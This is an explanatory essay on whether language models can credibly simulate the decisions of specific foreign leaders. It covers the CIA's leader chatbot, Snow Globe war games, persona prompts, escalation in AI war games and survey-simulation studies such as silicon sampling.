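# Can Language Models Credibly Simulate the Decisions of Specific Foreign Leaders?

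## What a simulated leader is and who uses one

A leader simulation is a language model that speaks or decides as a named political leader, such as a foreign president or prime minister. It answers a user's questions in the first person. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. That writing includes decades of speeches, interviews and press coverage, so a model can easily produce a passable imitation of a well-known leader. It is much harder to establish whether the imitation reliably predicts the real leader's decisions.

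The CIA is the best-known user, mainly because it chose to talk about its work. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of a January 2025 New York Times story, reports that the agency spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, called it "a fantastic example of an app" that the agency could put into use cheaply and fast. The story was largely about how the CIA buys technology, and his praise for the speed of the rollout is not evidence that the virtual leaders were accurate. Mulchandani was also wary of AI, which he had likened to a "crazy, drunk friend" eight months earlier, as Bajak (2024) reported in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*.

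Very little else is public. Nover noted at the time, in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, that the agency had not disclosed the underlying technology, whether contractors were involved, or how it protects conversations that are probably classified. No accuracy figures appear to have been published.

Later coverage of the CIA's AI plans does not mention the leader chatbot. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a speech on those plans. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments, and the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report, which is also the subject of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency clearly still wants such tools. Its director, John Ratcliffe,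 said that summer that it could not wait for a "risk-free approach to emerging tech", according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. A very short news item, Modern.az's *Putin's "twin" created* (2026), describes CIA "digital twins" of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, but it gives no source, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Profiles written at a distance

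The chatbot helps CIA analysts with a job they already had. According to The Star, teams comb through secret and public information and write profiles of foreign leaders to predict their behaviour. American intelligence has done this for more than eighty years.

In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. Langer could not examine Hitler, so he worked from Hitler's writings and speeches, published accounts, and interviews with people who had known him. At the end of the study, he listed ways Hitler's career might end, including death in battle, assassination, insanity and a military revolt. He judged suicide the most plausible, and Hitler killed himself in April 1945.

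The psychiatrist Jerrold Post later made the practice permanent by founding a CIA unit, the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior, which he led for about two decades. Its best-known work is the profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat that Jimmy Carter studied before hosting the Israeli and Egyptian leaders at Camp David in 1978. Meanwhile, academic political psychologists coded leaders' speeches for beliefs and traits.

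A written profile is easier to check than a chatbot's answer. Its author sets out evidence, draws an inference from it and signs it, so a sceptical colleague can look for the weak step. A model in character gives only the inference, in a confident first person. But profiling has no great public record of accuracy for a chatbot to match. Langer's prediction is famous because it came true, and one correct prediction is little evidence of how often the method works.

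### How a leader simulation works

The starting point is a general-purpose model. Its developers train it on one exercise, repeated an enormous number of times: given the text so far, assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the trained model in effect computes

p(reply | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

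and draws a reply from that distribution. What an analyst wants to know is the probability that a real leader takes a certain action in a certain situation. Everything that follows is an attempt to make the model's probabilities track the leader's, and nothing in the training guarantees that they will.

Training also stops on some date, called the training cutoff, and the model has no information about later events. Unless someone supplies the news, a simulation of a prime minister may not take into account that the finance minister has resigned or that a war has started. In a test based on a crisis from before the cutoff, the model may repeat what the leader did from its training data.

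Next, the developers tune the model to be a helpful assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people prefer. This makes the model good at following instructions, including instructions to play another person. It also makes the model cooperative and measured by default, and that manner can show through when it plays someone who lacks those traits.

The persona prompt turns the assistant into a simulated leader. It is ordinary text placed before the conversation, and in the formula above it changes only x, not the model. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes a typical prompt from opinion research, consisting of an instruction to stay objective and reflect the persona faithfully, a description of the persona, and a multiple-choice question, all given to the model once. For a head of government, the description would cover biography, aims, decision-making style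 and known grievances, and a crisis would replace the survey question.

Many builders then add documents to the prompt. With retrieval, software searches a store of speeches, interviews or reports for the passages closest to the question and pastes them in, which also partly solves the cutoff problem. Builders can also add documents by hand, as in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), where the prompt includes background reading, a list of past incidents and country profiles. The model must then make three decisions for each of five governments in each of two rounds, thirty in all, and give reasons for each. It plays an analyst who decides on behalf of governments, and the prompt names no leader, so the model doesn't have to work out what a particular person would do.

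Giving a model extra information about a politician seems to help even when the politician is famous. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models vote as individual members of that parliament and found that additional information in the prompt helped to steer them, although the politicians were probably already in the training data. The personas also had more effect when the model answered in open text before picking an option. Small choices of format can therefore change what a simulated politician does, which makes it harder to treat the result as evidence about the real one.

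Fine-tuning is an optional further step that changes the model itself. The builder continues training the model on chosen texts, such as a president's collected speeches, until its probabilities shift towards them. The result is a digital twin in a fairly strict sense, meaning a simulation of one real individual built from that person's own answers, words or past choices. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives in group deliberation, lists fine-tuning among the active lines of research on such twins. The hazard with a head of government is that nearly all the available text is public speech, so the model gets better at producing public speech. There are far fewer decisions to train on, and the discussions behind them seldom leave a transcript that outsiders can use.

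The last step is to repeat the run. The model draws its replies at random, so the same prompt can produce a blockade on one run and a summit on the next, and a careful user looks at the spread of outcomes. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) simulated a dispute between two invented Central Asian countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a province both want. They gave each country's leader either a "dove" persona, which put avoiding war above everything, or a "hawk" persona, and ran each pairing 20 times.

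| Leader of Azuristan | Leader of Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The persona text strongly affects the outcome. Hogan and Brennen contrast this with an earlier war-game study that used fixed menus of options and found language models poor at accounting for players' backgrounds. But the hawk personas told the model to pursue its aim "even if it requires starting a war", so a model that starts one is following its instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how a real hawk would behave.

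Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much credence in the raw probabilities. One reason is sample size, since a count of 4 in 20 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 8% to about 42%. Several hundred more runs would give a precise estimate of what the model does with this prompt, but they wouldn't bring the model any closer to a real leader.

### Snow Globe

The Azuristan game ran on Snow Globe, open-source software from In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit venture fund that the CIA helped found. A language model can fill every role, including that of the "control" agent, which moderates. Each player agent receives the history of the game so far, its persona and a question, by default "What action or actions do you take in response?" The control agent then combines the players' plans into an account of what happens next, and its standing instructions tell it to include unexpected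 consequences. In a fully automated game, language models therefore decide both what the leader does and how the world reacts, and nothing corrects a mistaken assumption that they share.

The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation has worked with In-Q-Tel on games of this kind. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an account of the games published in the agency's journal in December 2025, describes personas modelled on historical foreign leaders. The builders wrote each persona using public information from sites such as Wikipedia about the leader's political leanings, leadership style and decision-making preferences. This is the clearest public description of how people working with the CIA have built simulated leaders. The analysts' chatbot, which the paper does not mention, need not resemble these personas and may well draw on classified material.

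They found that personas can significantly shape the course of a game. They do not report comparing any simulated leader's decisions with those of the historical leader. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, because the model's training data very likely included the historical outcome.

In the most instructive result, the small open-source model Mistral 7B often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when that contradicted its assigned persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, did so less, and Brennan and colleagues found that larger models often capture the nuances of a persona more faithfully. They do not isolate the cause. Assistant tuning is a plausible one, though a small model may also just follow instructions less reliably. Both models are very old as of December 2026, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about current systems. The type of error still matters,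 because an analyst who saw only the output could not have known whether a conciliatory decision reflected the leader's persona or the model's own tendency.

Mistral 7B is a small, limited model, but it runs on an ordinary gaming laptop. Hogan and Brennen call local operation crucial where users cannot share information with outsiders, as in most intelligence work. The model's training data ended in 2022. Players in a preliminary test still asked it about current events, and some became frustrated when it could not help.

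For the main game, in April 2025, the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o. Six people played, each with an AI assistant that had a set temperament such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Tactician". In a survey afterwards, every respondent agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", "three-quarters" said it had helped them or their team, and the average rating for the experience was 4.25 out of 5. The last two figures are consistent with four of the six players having responded. So few people's favourable impressions of a generic adviser are weak evidence about simulated leaders.

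None of this counts against Snow Globe as a war game. Brennan and colleagues treat hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, as an advantage, because a game set among fictional countries needs invention. Other war-gamers want similar invention when they have a model play the opposing state, as *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) did for a NATO crisis in the Arctic. A game can challenge its players without forecasting anything. But when someone uses the simulated leader to assess the real one, a plausible invention is an error.

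### What "credible" can mean

People who call a simulated leader credible may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the simulation sounds like the leader: it uses the same stock phrases, raises the same historical grievances, and has the same habit of answering a question with a question. Researchers could test this by asking readers to tell real passages from generated ones. Language models should do well on this test because their developers trained them to predict how a text will continue.

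A stronger claim is that the simulation has face validity, meaning that people who know the leader find its answers plausible. A country specialist will catch errors that a casual reader misses, such as an alliance the leader would never join. But she is comparing the answers with her own expectations, and the model has probably trained on articles by her and her colleagues. If the experts share a misreading of the leader, the simulation may repeat the error, and they will still find its answers plausible.

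The claim that matters for policy is predictive validity, meaning that the simulation's choices match what the real person later does. Some researchers already hold AI stand-ins to a similar standard. Jarrett and colleagues (2025), whose work *Habermolt* describes as the closest to its own, require that an agent, however eloquent it is, reach the same collective outcome that the human it represents would have reached.

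A simulation does not need to copy a person's mind to have predictive validity. CENTREPEACE's *Copies of the Mind?*, a report on a lecture that the political scientist Jan Kleiner gave at Masaryk University in September 2026, says that a synthetic twin can imitate how a person writes, answers or makes choices, and treats whether it is a copy of the mind as a separate question. That seems right, but imitating someone's writing is also very different from imitating their choices, and a simulation can do one without the other.

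In an invented example, President Dravik of Sorenia has threatened for years to close a strait that neighbouring Velland needs for its grain exports. Velland announces that it will host a foreign naval base, and an analyst asks a simulated Dravik how he will respond. The simulation replies, "We have been patient, and they took patience for weakness. From Monday the strait is closed to every ship that serves our enemies." A former ambassador to Sorenia recognises the line about patience, which Dravik has used for a decade. The desk officer finds the decision plausible because Dravik closed the strait for two days in an earlier quarrel and his party would expect at least as much now. On Monday the real Dravik gives a furious speech and recalls his envoy, but he leaves the strait open because his finance minister has told him privately that Sorenia can't meet its next debt payment without the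 transit fees.

The ambassador was right about the voice, and the desk officer was right that closure was reasonable to expect. But the decision depended on a private conversation that neither of them knew about and that the model had no information about. If the simulation had been repeated and 17 of 20 runs had ended in closure, the analyst might have written down 85% and held the same mistaken view with more confidence.

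A correct answer would not have settled much either. Suppose Dravik has made ten such threats and carried out one. The rule "Dravik does nothing" is then right nine times in ten, while a simulation that takes his rhetoric at face value is right only once. A simple rule like this is a baseline. A simulated Dravik has shown predictive skill only if it beats the baseline over many decisions, with its answers recorded before the real Dravik acts.

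## Three views of what a simulated leader can tell an analyst

Writers on simulated leaders disagree about whether a simulation could pass that test and whether it needs to. Some expect it to anticipate what a leader will do. Others want a practice opponent for people preparing for a negotiation or a crisis, and think it should not be asked for forecasts. A third group expects the simulation to give analysts a false picture of the leader without their being able to notice. Few of these writers hold strictly to one view, and some of the sharpest critics would still let a model help a team that plays the adversary.

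### Simulation can anticipate a leader

Andrew Moore, an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, foresees bots that simulate Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping so that diplomats can test responses to a crisis. His forecast appears in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR story from May 2025. Gerald McMahon had made a stronger claim a year earlier, in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy*. He noted that companies build chatbots of dead relatives, and asked why a foreign ministry should not do the same with its rivals. He wrote that an avatar built from an official's speeches, videos, writings, emails and phone calls could give "a reliable sense of an adversary's thinking". Officials could then play out probable responses and counter-responses before a negotiation, though McMahon thought the technology might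 be far off.

The most detailed version is in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* by Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat. He begins with language-model agents trained on a counterpart's negotiating style, previous positions and official rhetoric, which would show American diplomats how the other side might react to different proposals. Later, the diplomats might negotiate against "a virtual twin of the counterpart". Or two agents, one for each side, could negotiate thousands of times, after which the system would recommend moves and estimate their effects. In Slunkin's invented sample of the output, mentioning a treaty from 1963, together with a joint oil-field project and a compromise on prisoners, raises the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent.

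The reasoning behind these proposals has four premises, the last two of which usually go unstated:

1. A head of government leaves a record large enough to show how he or she makes decisions.
2. A model can take in more of that record than any team of analysts.
3. When the model plays the leader, what it has taken in shapes its choices as well as its phrasing.
4. The leader will go on deciding in much the same way.

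If all four premises hold, a simulated decision is evidence about the real one. The first is appealing in Putin's case. The Russia Program's *What is Putin thinking?* presents a database of more than a thousand of his speeches, spanning more than 20 years, which its builders say "reveal his thought patterns". They analyse the speeches statistically and don't simulate Putin, so their work supports the idea that the record is informative but doesn't show whether a model playing him would use it well.

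Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, since no analyst rereads a thousand speeches before a meeting. Slunkin would also give the models decades of State Department cables, National Security Council memos and intelligence reports. That strengthens the case considerably, because cables record some of what foreign leaders told American diplomats in private, which a chatbot trained on public text lacks.

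Slunkin gives the least support to the third premise, which needs it most. He says agents trained this way can model the other side's behaviour, but he cites no test of whether they do.

Cost is a separate argument for simulation. Human red teams, who play the adversary in an exercise, are expensive and hard to scale, and as Wolfe points out, they depend on which analysts are available and what biases they bring. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, makes the same case, listing savings on travel, fees and "grumpy consultants playing the enemy". Games would also be shorter, so a team could play several instead of a single expensive one. All this makes an accurate simulation more valuable without improving its accuracy.

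People are already building such tools. In April 2025, The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* described Strategic Headwinds, a CSIS project to help Western diplomats in talks on Ukraine. Its builders gave a model data from 45 experts who had played a negotiation game, specialists' answers to a questionnaire about trade-offs, media analyses, and 374 peace agreements and ceasefires. A user enters preferences on territory, security, justice and economics. The model then drafts an agreement and scores, from one to ten, how likely Russia, Ukraine, America and Europe are to find each part satisfactory, negotiable or unacceptable. CSIS gave the tool to government negotiators from Ukraine, America and Europe. A published summary of the article also mentions "leader-specific behavioural models" and AI "advisers" modelled on historical leaders.

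The scores are for Russia, though, not for Putin. They also partly reflect what the experts already believed about Russia, so a negotiator learns less than she might think when the scores agree with her own specialists. North Star, a system from the former Harvard professor Arvid Bell, is closer to a leader simulation. According to dev.ua's *I don't want to destroy the world*, it uses behavioural models of world leaders to predict the consequences of wars, sanctions and political decisions. The headline's claim that it can prevent wars would need a long record of correct forecasts to support it.

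When a model performs badly, supporters of this view tend to blame the data. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS lab behind Strategic Headwinds, told Michigan Public that when his team asked a system about "deterrence in the Arctic", it speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen's remedy is to train models on peace treaties and diplomatic cables. That should work for vocabulary, but it is less promising for simulating a particular foreign leader, because a government has plenty of its own cables and very few of the other side's.

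McMahon also saw that successful simulations could undermine the fourth premise. If rivals could predict a leader from his data, he would have reason to restrict access to it, add misleading material, or even accept a short-term loss in a trade deal or a conflict to "scramble the algorithm". As simulations improved, a leader's past behaviour would become less useful for predicting his next decision.

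### Simulation is for rehearsal

The second view drops most of these claims but keeps the use of the simulation as a practice opponent. Its main premise is that a planner can learn from a move she hadn't considered even if the adversary never makes it. On this view, the simulation should reveal new options and weak assumptions, and users should judge it by whether it makes them better prepared.

Hogan and Brennen, who built Snow Globe, don't expect "a single 'correct' answer" because the outcome of any complicated situation depends on many small details, and nobody can put all of them into the simulation. They look instead at the range of results over many runs. In the invented case of President Dravik, an analyst who wanted a rehearsal might have learned more from the three runs that left the strait open than from the 17 that closed it, if one of the three had prompted her to ask about Sorenia's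 debts.

This use also suits language models because they are clearly good at working from prose descriptions. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation built an automated war game whose computer players followed hand-written rules. According to a 1984 progress report that Hogan and Brennen quote, turning prose descriptions into fewer than half a dozen models of escalation would be "both painful and interesting" and take most of the year. Snow Globe accepts the prose description as it is. A planner can make the opposing president more cautious or more isolated, run the crisis again the same afternoon, and let a colleague take over any of the roles. Hogan and Brennen think that repeated runs can show causal relationships between leaders' personalities and outcomes. That is true within the game, but applying those relationships to real leaders requires all the premises of the first view.

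Like a model, a retired ambassador who plays Xi in an exercise is only a stand-in for him. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that users should judge AI players against "the bar of human gameplay, not perfection". They point out that human players bring backgrounds no experiment can fully control, that their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and that games push them towards action in a way real life does not. With a model, the designer sets the player's background and information, and can complete hundreds of runs in hours, whereas human games would take months to reach dozens.

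But League and Dawson also explain that repetition can't correct a model's biases, because every instance shares them. If a butcher rests his thumb on the scale, they write, weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. Detecting the bias requires "calibration against something outside the model". This is a problem for rehearsal as well as for prediction. If a model's biases rule out a president's resignation, no number of runs will include one, and the planner will mistake the model's range for the range of what could happen. Five human role-players are slower and more expensive, but they are less likely to share all their blind spots.

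League and Dawson only partly hold this view. They agree with critics that games played entirely by AI are much better evidence about the models than about how people would fight a war. They still want such games because they expect AI to advise real decision-makers and think planners should know what advice it would give. That is a good reason to study models, but it doesn't make them any better at simulating Xi.

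CSIS also takes this view, although its tool for scoring Russia's reactions from one to ten might suggest a more ambitious one. Its report on AI and peace scenarios in Ukraine, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, concludes that AI can process historical data and "help structure policy discussions" but cannot replace the human decisions that determine war and peace.

The weak point of the second view is that rehearsal is hard to separate from prediction. If a delegation practises ten times against a simulated president who always gives way at the third demand, the delegates will probably come to expect the same of the real one, even if nobody tells them to. A practice opponent must make moves that the real leader might make, though it need not predict the next one. Rehearsal therefore requires some accuracy, though less than forecasting does, and its supporters seldom say how much.

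### Simulation misleads

Those who hold the third view claim that the model reproduces a leader's reputation rather than how the leader decides, that the decisive facts are secret, and that nobody can check the result. No single author argues all three claims in their strongest form.

The first view comes mostly from *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) by Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, who directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They wrote it after a series of experiments in which models playing nuclear powers escalated readily. They argue that calling such exercises war games is a "category error", because a war game is a method for studying human judgement under pressure. A game among models produces data about the models instead. A war game's value lies largely in showing how and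 why the players decide, including which intelligence they discount and whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. The players also explain their decisions in a debriefing afterwards. This evidence is hard to replace because there has never been a nuclear war between states to learn from.

Their second argument concerns a model's training data and bears more directly on simulated leaders. The classic writing on nuclear strategy is about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is much less on how to accept a defeat or stop a war after limited nuclear use. In public, governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if the adversary believes the threat. Officials and experts question in private how credible those threats are, but little of that discussion is likely to reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that a model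 has absorbed "a highly curated picture of nuclear resolve".

They offer this as a plausible explanation of why models escalate, but say they are very uncertain about how models weigh their sources. League and Dawson suspect instead that models escalate because of the objectives a game assigns to its players. This dispute matters less for simulating a leader than it seems to. Any leader who bargains in public has a reason to sound more committed than he is, and a model that learns from his public words will learn that exaggeration, whether or not such exaggeration explains the results of nuclear war games.

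Critics who point to secrecy can cite people who are enthusiastic about AI. Ewbank (2024), a former head of the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation, argued for the Aspen Institute that human spies remain valuable because some of what intelligence agencies most want to know will never exist outside the heads of dictators and terrorists. Stefan Heumann, who co-directs a Berlin think tank on technology policy, told Michigan Public that AI "won't magically solve our intelligence problems on closed societies like North Korea or Russia". He added that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations. Reddie pointed out in the same story that the United States publishes a great deal and its adversaries do not. A simulation would therefore have the least material on leaders of closed societies, the ones an American analyst is likely to want help with.

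A newer objection reverses the first view's second premise. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that a language model is a worse player because it draws on more information than even the best-informed policy expert. People forget things, in patterns nobody fully understands, and they bring grudges. Cohen writes about players in war games, but the point applies at least as well to heads of government. A president acts on what he has read and remembered and what his staff chose to tell him, so a model trained on the whole record may reason from facts he never had in mind.

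Builders can partly address this. Snow Globe can give each player its own incomplete history of the game, and a persona prompt can describe a grudge. Neither removes what the model learned in training, and a described grudge may not affect a decision as a real one does. Still, Cohen's reasons don't fully support her doubt that language models will ever run such games as an expert does.

The claim that nobody can check the result gets its best support from Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*. They identify three difficulties in evaluating AI on foreign policy:

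- **Representation.** In the board game Diplomacy, a program can list the legal moves. Real governments have no such list, and a negotiation can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. A multiple-choice test leaves out most of what a leader could do.
- **Inference.** Leaders' preferences are partly private, and leaders misrepresent them on purpose. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had acted differently.
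- **Specification.** A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival all at once. Deciding what counts as success is therefore partly a political act.

These problems do not affect a simulated leader equally. Specification is a serious problem for an AI that gives advice, but much less of one for a forecast, where the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether the strait is open on Monday. Careful wording of the question can also reduce the representation problem. The problem of inference is much harder to avoid. Policymakers mostly want conditional answers, such as what a president will do with and without sanctions, but they can observe only one of the two. Slunkin's 34 percent is one such conditional answer. To check it, someone would need to compare many similar negotiations in which diplomats did and didn't make the recommended offer.

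Pozniak and Sania also screened 79,954 records of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluate AI on statecraft. That is few, given that governments are already using these systems. Seven of the 12 use stand-ins such as Diplomacy or Civilization-style strategy games. The other five deal with real-world statecraft and cover military decision support, war games, escalation, territorial disputes and ethical trade-offs in international events. None of the five examines whether a simulated leader decides as the real one does. The count leaves out related work on domestic politicians, such as the simulation of votes in the European Parliament.

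Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments or their suppliers may run classified evaluations. The CIA, for example, could have a detailed scorecard for its chatbot. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that outsiders can't check these simulations. Pozniak and Sania want tests of small, well-defined tasks, such as mapping an actor's interests and constraints with sources attached, and comparisons between people alone, models alone and the two together. They don't tell governments to give up on the models.

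Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is stricter. He argues that war games that rely on language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without "an auditable safety case", meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that use. Until such a case exists, he would use the games to find faults in AI agents that might influence decisions. He warns of failures such as "role collapse" and "decision laundering", and says ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in these settings.

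Panda and Reddie accept more uses for models. They would have models write scenarios, prepare answers to players' likely requests for information and sort through debriefing notes. They would also accept them as red-team assistants that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. They say none of this requires a model "to simulate human strategic judgment". That is right for the first three tasks. But a list of an adversary's likely responses is a set of rough predictions about human judgement, and if the model's picture of the adversary is as distorted as Panda and Reddie believe, the list will be too. On this point they are closer to the second view than their talk of a category error suggests.

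### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about what a simulation is for, and no experiment will settle that. The rest is factual and turns on seven questions:

1. Language models can imitate the survey answers of large groups. Does that success carry over to the choices of one person?
2. When a model plays an official whose decisions are on record, how often does it match them, and does it beat a simple baseline?
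3. Do personas exaggerate the traits their subjects are known for, or drift towards a generic answer, as the charge of simulating a reputation implies?
4. When a model plays the adversary in a war game, does it behave as human players do, and do the people facing it learn anything they would otherwise have missed?
5. How much does a leader's public record reveal about decisions made in private?
6. Does a model in character predict better than experts, or better than the same model when someone simply asks it for a probability?
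7. Do policymakers who practise against a simulated adversary prepare better for the real one, or do they start planning against the simulation?

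## Does success with survey populations carry over to one person?

Much of the optimism about simulated people comes from opinion research, where language models can often reproduce the overall results of a survey. This success is only limited evidence that a model can imitate one president.

### Silicon sampling

Silicon sampling uses a language model to answer survey questions as simulated respondents. A team at Brigham Young University introduced the method in 2023 with GPT-3. The researchers took people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each person's answers into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and a few other details. GPT-3 then completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for…".

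The backstories also correct a bias in the training data. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model's unprompted answer reflects the wrong mix of people. If researchers draw the backstories B from a representative survey, the estimated vote is

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | B) × P(B)

The survey supplies the mix of people, P(B), and the model supplies only the vote of each kind of person, P(vote | B). The totals came out fairly close:

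| Election | Republican candidate | Simulated support | Support among the real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mitt Romney | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | Donald Trump | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it cannot have memorised the 2020 result. Its six-point error that year was the largest of the three, but it is respectable for a model trained without news of the campaign.

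The team called the underlying property "algorithmic fidelity": the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

1. Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Readers can work out from an answer the attitudes and background in the backstory behind it.
3. Answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
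4. Relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

GPT-3 did well on all the criteria. When people saw short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, they judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. To test the fourth criterion, the team gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to 11 questions and had it produce the twelfth. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated and human figures differed by 0.026 on average.

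A simulated president could meet the first three criteria and still be useless for prediction, because those criteria concern whether the text is convincing and fits the prompt. Only the fourth concerns what people do, but the team tested it on groups. They said that algorithmic fidelity "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

"Out of One, Many" does report one comparison with individual respondents. In most subgroups, GPT-3's predicted vote matched the real respondent's between 80% and 90% of the time. But the backstory given to GPT-3 included the respondent's party and ideology, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. Predicting votes from party alone would probably have been about as accurate. The match was poor for pure independents, whose votes can't be predicted that way.

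In 2024 political scientists at Vanderbilt University published a more sceptical study of ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the model profiles of 7,530 respondents from the same election survey and asked it to rate 16 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They repeated this 30 times per person, producing more than 3.6 million ratings. In the main comparison, every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose standard, but the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also largely right.

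The simulation matched the human data less well on measures other than averages. The simulated ratings varied too little, so a researcher who used them to plan a study of partisan hostility would have concluded that 33 respondents were enough, when the real data showed that almost ten times as many were needed. Estimates of how traits such as age or income related to warmth towards each group differed significantly between the simulated and human data in 48% of cases. In about a third of those, the estimate had the wrong sign, so a trait associated with warmer feelings among real people was associated with colder ones in the simulation. The same prompt also gave noticeably milder ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

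Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their exact figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The researchers' questions about spread, relationships and stability remain more useful, and later teams have asked them of newer models.

### What newer tests found

Simulations of survey populations are now accurate enough in aggregate to be useful for many purposes. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) describes a system small enough to run on a laptop. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time. Two general-purpose models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, scored 82.9% and 80.9% after seeing a few examples, and a statistical model that used only demographics scored 76.8%. On opinion surveys, the system's simulated distribution of answers differed from the real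 one by about 6 percentage points. On new questions, the Claude models did better than the specialised system, with errors between 3 and 4 points.

A broader test from a year earlier shows how much depends on the questions and the yardstick. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to personality tests, and had 45 models predict how a population would divide among the possible answers. Their score is, in essence,

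S = 100 × (1 − D(human, model) / D(human, uniform))

Here D is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, and "uniform" means an equal share for every option. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an uninformed one scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These scores are well out of date.

The finding about tuning may be more durable. Training a model to follow instructions made it better at questions most people agree on and worse at questions that divide people, partly because the training pushed it towards a single answer. Analysts most want help with questions that divide well-informed people.

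Neither of these tests measures accuracy for individuals. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) measured it in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a working draft from January. They gave models the profiles of real respondents from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans and asked for each person's position on 30 policy questions. The draft's abstract gives the number of models as 18, but its results table lists 30. The best models matched the real respondent about 72% of the time and the worst about 60%. By the draft's figures, always naming the majority's position would have been right about 57% of the time, so the best models made roughly a third fewer errors than that rule would have.

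Much of the improvement seems to have come from party labels. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on whether the profile described a Democrat or a Republican and much less on anything else about the person, so the simulated members of each party were too typical of it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate of support for a policy was off by an average of 10 percentage points for the whole sample, but by 18 points among Democrats and 30 among Republicans. The overall error was smaller because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

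The draft also warns that models are especially poor at simulating rare profiles, such as Black Republicans. This would matter a great deal for heads of government, whose profiles are extremely rare, but the figures only weakly support the claim. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so it seems to have had trouble with Republicans in general.

Another of their experiments tested whether the order of facts in a persona affects the answers. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. Support for one abortion policy ranged from 21% to 41% depending on the order. They ran this test only on that model, which is now obsolete, and current models may be much less sensitive to order. Anyone who writes a persona prompt for a president could shuffle the paragraphs and run it again to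 see whether the answer depends on the president's biography or on the order of the paragraphs. This check takes little effort.

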